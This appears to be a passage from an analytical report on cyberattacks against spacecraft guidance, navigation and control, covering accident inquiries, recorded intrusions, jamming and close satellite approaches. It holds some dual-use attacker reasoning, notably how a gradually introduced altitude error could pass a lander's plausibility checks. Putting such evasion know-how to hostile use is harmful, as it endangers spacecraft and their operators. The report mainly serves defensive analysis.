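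All three craft used conventional navigation software, so the accidents provide little evidence about how easily an attacker could fool a neural network. But a controller that acted on a wrong estimate from such a network could cause the same damage.

### Checks added since

The clearest changes are on XRISM, the satellite that replaced Hitomi. It has three star sensors instead of two and a sun sensor with a wider field of view, according to *Status of x-ray imaging and spectroscopy mission (XRISM)*. Engineers also reworked the system that detects and responds to faults. These changes should make a similar error easier to notice.

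JAXA also reviewed its other satellites against three rules: software should not ignore a star tracker for long periods, it should use the sun sensor or the power from the solar panels to detect a wrong attitude, and operators should test new control settings before sending them.

The first rule could help an attacker if engineers applied it alone. Hitomi's software should have started trusting the star tracker again, because the tracker was right and the estimate was wrong. But if an attacker has compromised the tracker, the estimate might be the correct one, and a rule that always accepts the tracker after a long disagreement would let in false readings. The second rule addresses this by adding independent evidence about which one is correct.

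Tolker-Nielsen recommends that software for future Mars landers reject negative altitudes, sudden jumps in altitude and accelerations greater than gravity allows during the final descent. It should also compare its measurements with the expected timeline. The inquiry found these recommendations largely matched plans that ESA and its contractors already had for the next lander, but plans are weaker evidence than checks that have worked in flight.

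Such checks would catch an error as large as Schiaparelli's, but an attacker could choose a smaller one. Schiaparelli was designed to switch off its engines about 2 m above the ground. If the calculated altitude were 50 m too low, a similar lander would switch them off at 52 m and hit the ground at about 20 m/s, without calculating a negative altitude. To pass the other checks, the attacker would have to introduce the error gradually.

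The DART investigators recommended that future autonomous rendezvous craft have collision-avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also wanted engineers to test how a craft behaves when a sensor gives poor readings, because the DART team had considered only complete sensor failures.

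## Recorded interference and intrusions

No attacker is publicly known to have misled a spacecraft's GNC system. Attacks on the space industry are common, but nearly all hit websites, office networks or customers' equipment. In the closest documented case, an intruder apparently gained the ability to command a NASA satellite in 2008 but sent no commands.

### What the 407 operations hit

In *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, Poirier (2026), a cyber defence researcher at ETH Zurich, counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025. The count draws on hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. Maldonado (2026) reports in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* that none of the operations reached a satellite in orbit.

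An earlier study, Poirier's *Hacking the Cosmos* (2024), gives a better idea of what such operations hit. It covers the war in Ukraine from February 2022 to September 2024. Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks* reports the share of the study's 124 operations that hit each type of target.

| Target | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Websites, login pages and computers of companies and agencies | 76% |
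| Users' equipment, such as modems and satellite phones | 10% |
| Software suppliers | 3% |
| Ground segment | 2% |
| Satellites in orbit | None identified |

Only two or three of the 124 operations targeted the ground segment, which includes the stations that command satellites. About two thirds of the 124 were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Such an attack could affect GNC only indirectly, for instance by delaying collision warnings.

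Both counts rely heavily on attackers' own announcements, but some attackers exaggerate and others stay silent. Poirier's study of the Gaza war found 237 operations, and all but one of the identified groups were pro-Palestinian. *Cyber warfare in space* (2025) notes that pro-Israeli groups may have operated in secret.

The total also depends on what counts as an operation. Russia's state satellite operator says it withstood more than 10,000 cyberattacks in 2025 (www1.ru, *10 thousand attacks and 350 threats*, 2026). It classes over 350 of them as attempts to disrupt its satellites, nearly as many as Poirier's worldwide total. The company had an interest in advertising its defences, and some of those attempts may have been radio jamming.

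The 407 operations are not a random sample of all attacks, because a state that can break into a satellite has little reason to announce it on Telegram. Finding none against satellites therefore does not suggest that the true share is below about 0.7%, as it would in a random sample.

### Two measures of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Via Satellite's June article *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* takes its figure from a webinar on 23 June, in which Norm Laudermilch, security chief of the satellite-imagery company Vantor, said that "we're operating at a tempo about 400% above" the level before the war. That would be five times the earlier level, but it is unclear from the remark what was measured, and no published count supports the figure.

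Poirier's figures, by contrast, show fewer operations in the more recent conflict. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) lists at least 25 operations linked to the conflict in its first two months, compared with more than 67 during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Most of the 2025 operations hit company websites and disrupted no space systems, according to Via Satellite (2025).

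Both accounts could be right, because a company's security team sees failed attempts that never become public, while Poirier sees mainly what attackers choose to publish. Police had also closed several prominent criminal forums, which made attackers harder to track. Poirier judged that the 2026 operations were fewer but more sophisticated, and that states ran more of them.

The data thefts in this war matter more for GNC than the website attacks. Mobir, a group that the security company FalconFeeds links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, said it had taken data on satellite designs from several Emirati companies. It published pictures of system architectures and a video that appeared to show it deleting files at one of the companies, Space42. The video supports the claim of a break-in but doesn't confirm everything Mobir said it took.

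Design documents could show an attacker weaknesses like Hitomi's, and stolen passwords could be even more useful. Kratos' *Threat briefing year in review 2026 space threat assessment* describes dozens of aerospace and defence organisations whose cloud logins malware had stolen. An attacker would still have to get from an office account to a satellite control system, and operators often keep the two separate.

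### Landsat-7 and Terra

The best-known case involving spacecraft control is a set of four incidents involving two American Earth-observation satellites. A commission that advises the US Congress on China reported them in 2011, and SpaceRef's *2011 Report to Congress* (2011) reproduces the passage describing them.

| Date | Satellite | Minimum duration | Progress towards commanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
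| 20 October 2007 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes | Not stated |
| 20 June 2008 | Terra | 2 minutes | Completed every step, sent no commands |
| 23 July 2008 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes | Did not complete every step |
| 22 October 2008 | Terra | 9 minutes | Completed every step, sent no commands |

Someone who could command Terra might have been able to turn it or fire its thrusters without deceiving its sensors. Nothing in the report suggests that either satellite turned, changed orbit or calculated a wrong position.

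In *Hacked Satellites?*, Grego (2011) disputed how the commission presented the evidence. NASA confirmed two "suspicious events" involving Terra but did not specifically call them hacking. It said nobody had sent commands, taken or altered data, or caused damage. The US Geological Survey (USGS) confirmed the Landsat-7 anomalies but did not know their source, according to Earth Imaging Journal's *NASA Earth Observation Satellites Hacked by China?*.

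The link to China is weaker than the evidence of interference. The commission said it had included the incidents because the techniques resembled those in Chinese military writings, not because it had specific evidence of who was responsible. Grego, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced those writings to a single book by an academic administrator with little apparent influence on Chinese policy. General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, said the United States could not attribute the incidents. Redmondmag's *China Asserts No Involvement in US Satellite Hacks* (2011) reports that China denied involvement.

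Grego also doubted that anyone would have a motive. Both satellites take fairly coarse pictures that are free to the public, and China had run a ground station that received Landsat data. This makes espionage an unlikely aim, but a low-value satellite could be a good target for practice.

The draft report said the satellites used a commercial ground station on Svalbard, in Norway, that relied on the internet to transfer files, but the final version left this out. The station's operator served more than 60 satellites, and Grego noted that the commission did not say whether any others had similar trouble. If they had, an intrusion at the station would be a more likely explanation than faults in two satellites.

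Grego argued that one could infer little from the case about military satellites, which presumably would not depend on an outside company connected to the internet. That distinction is reasonable for the most secret satellites, but armed forces also rely on commercial ones, as Ukraine's did when Russia attacked Viasat in 2022.

### ROSAT and the Sun

ROSAT was a German, American and British X-ray telescope launched in 1990. In September 1998 it swung out of control during a turn, and sunlight badly damaged one of its detectors. Some accounts blame hackers. If they are right, this would be the only known case of a cyberattack ruining a spacecraft by turning it.

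The claim goes back to a 1999 advisory by Thomas Talleur, a senior cyber-security investigator at NASA. The advisory is not public, but according to 2008 press accounts, Talleur described intrusions from Russia into computers used by X-ray astronomers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and wrote that ROSAT's failure coincided with them. Some of the affected computers reportedly dealt with satellite command software, so the theory is conceivable.

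However, ROSAT already had an ordinary fault that could explain the accident. Its main star tracker had failed in April 1998, and controllers were using a substitute from another instrument. During the September turn, a reaction wheel reached its maximum speed and could no longer control the rotation. Physics Today's *ROSAT retrospective* (2011) also attributes the end of the mission to attitude control problems and explains them without an attacker.

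The 1998 accident was less unusual than the hacking story makes it seem, because ROSAT had already had a similar one in January 1991. The satellite tumbled and its telescope swept across the Sun, which burned a hole in a detector's window. Engineers never fully explained that failure, but suspected that radiation had upset the onboard computers.

The attacker's route is also unclear. Controllers ran ROSAT from Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany, not from Goddard. NASA HEASARC's *The ROSAT Satellite* says they had contact for eight minutes on five or six orbits in a row, followed by about 16 hours without any. An intruder at Goddard would have needed a way to get harmful instructions into the German centre's commands, and no public evidence shows that such a way existed. The intrusion may well have happened, but the evidence that it damaged ROSAT is poor.

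### Attacks that left the satellite alone

On 24 February 2022, a few hours before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian military intelligence attacked Viasat's KA-SAT network, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. The World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025) says the attack disrupted more than 40,000 terminals across Europe. The attackers achieved a military aim by disabling modems on the ground. They did not touch the satellite's GNC, and the satellite kept working.

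Another claim from that war concerned spacecraft operations more directly. In March 2022 a group called Network Battalion 65 announced that it had breached Russia's space agency, Roscosmos, and disabled a "vehicle monitoring system". Roscosmos denied it. *Hacktivism Goes Orbital* (2024) examines the material the group released and identifies weaknesses the group could have used. These findings make a breach of some ground computers plausible, but they do not show that anyone lost control of a satellite.

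Attackers have practical reasons to choose ground targets. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, argues that they can be attacked more precisely, while an attack in orbit could damage the attacker's own satellites or draw in other countries. Laudermilch suggests that a simpler attack can be enough, comparing hacking a spacecraft to hacking a car's computer instead of slashing a tyre. Ground targets can also be hit with ordinary weapons. On 9 March 2026, a Hezbollah missile destroyed ground stations in Israel belonging to the satellite operator SES.

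This preference may weaken as spacecraft become more autonomous. A craft that needs little contact with the ground can keep flying after its control centre fails, which gives attackers more reason to target its sensors or software.

### Navigation interference seen from orbit

Satellites regularly pass through GNSS interference aimed at targets below them. From 2017, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used a receiver on the International Space Station to monitor jamming and spoofing around the world. Over three years they found an especially powerful source in Syria. NASA's CYGNSS satellites, which use reflected GPS signals to study the sea surface, have also detected jamming from the ground.

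These measurements show that transmitters aimed at aircraft, drones or ships can affect receivers hundreds of kilometres up. How much such interference degrades a satellite's own navigation remains unclear from these data, because CYGNSS collects reflections with Earth-facing antennas, which are more exposed than those that satellites normally use to navigate. There appears to be no public case in which GNSS interference made a satellite turn or manoeuvre wrongly.

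ISS Tracker's *The U.S. must defend the final frontier against cyberattacks* quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that adversaries are using jammers against American satellites. This is not by itself evidence of an attack on guidance, navigation and control, because jamming a communications satellite usually interrupts its service without changing its position or attitude.

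### When satellites approach each other

Countries have a stronger motive to deceive each other's military satellites when the satellites fly close together. In 2017 the Russian satellite Luch-Olymp approached Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian satellite that carries military communications, and France later accused Russia of espionage. In 2020 US officials complained that a Russian satellite was following an American reconnaissance satellite. The United States also uses satellites to inspect other countries' craft in geosynchronous orbit.

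China has demonstrated operations at closer range. In January 2022 its Shijian-21 satellite took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. In 2024 five Chinese satellites manoeuvred around one another in low orbit, which a US Space Force general compared to a dogfight. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes China's close approaches in geosynchronous orbit as increasingly sophisticated.

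None of these approaches is known to have involved an attack on GNC, and many have peaceful explanations. A satellite that can tow a dead one could clear debris or move an opponent's satellite. The owner of a satellite under inspection often cannot tell whether the approach is hostile. Misleading the approaching satellite's camera might seem safer to the owner than firing at the satellite, since it leaves no debris if it works. But it could cause a collision if the approaching satellite miscalculated the distance.

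Guard satellites would lead to more such encounters. *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) reports that the British startup Shield Space wants to protect satellites with swarms of up to 100 small autonomous craft armed with lasers. The company is talking about deploying 100 of them for less than £100 million.

A guard satellite of that price and size would probably rely on cameras, because a rendezvous lidar can outweigh a small satellite. It would also have to estimate the pose of an uncooperative approaching spacecraft, whose owner might have painted a pattern on it to cause errors in that estimate.

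An opponent could also exploit the guards without deceiving any sensor. It could make repeated harmless approaches until they had little fuel left, then make a real one. The guards' software would have to determine which approaches justified a response, and an error could cause the collision the guards were meant to prevent.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

The lack of public attacks on GNC is better evidence against frequent, obvious attacks than against rare or subtle ones. Suppose each attack has a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay secret is:

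chance of an empty record = 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of attacks. After 10 attacks, there would still be a 35% chance that the public knew of none. It would take 29 attacks for that chance to fall below 5%. If half of all attacks became public, five would be enough. Nobody knows the true disclosure rate, and it probably varies a great deal. Independent trackers would notice a satellite breaking up, but only its operator might notice a slight pointing error.

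Operators may not disclose attacks because doing so can worry customers and help attackers learn what worked. Roscosmos publicly acknowledged attacks under Dmitry Rogozin, who argued with hackers online, but stopped after Yuri Borisov replaced him in 2022. Most of the 15 recorded operations against the agency date from Rogozin's last months in charge. Attackers may have lost interest when the agency stopped reacting, or their attacks may have become less visible.

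Some operators do not know that interference has occurred. The October 2007 interference with Landsat-7 was discovered only after a similar event nine months later. Poirier describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which either there are no attacks on board satellites or there are attacks that nobody has the data to see. The US Department of Homeland Security has released research to support onboard threat detection, which could begin to show which is true.

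A fault and an attack can look alike even in good telemetry. A hostile component might have produced telemetry like Hitomi's. Investigators could explain that accident because they knew the satellite's software and could reproduce each step. An operator whose old satellite runs a supplier's proprietary code might only be able to identify the most likely cause, usually a malfunction, and so could miss an attack. The ROSAT story suggests that a malfunction can also be mistaken for an attack.

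Identifying who was responsible for an attack can take years, even when the attack is widely known. In 2023, hackers presenting themselves as supporters of the Wagner mercenary group disrupted Dozor-Teleport, a Russian satellite communications company. The Ukrainian Cyber Alliance admitted responsibility in August 2025, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025*. That outage was too large to miss, but a small navigation error would give investigators much less evidence, and an attacker might never claim it.

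No public case involves an attack on a learned GNC component. Few such components have flown, and the first attack on one could easily be mistaken for a neural network error.
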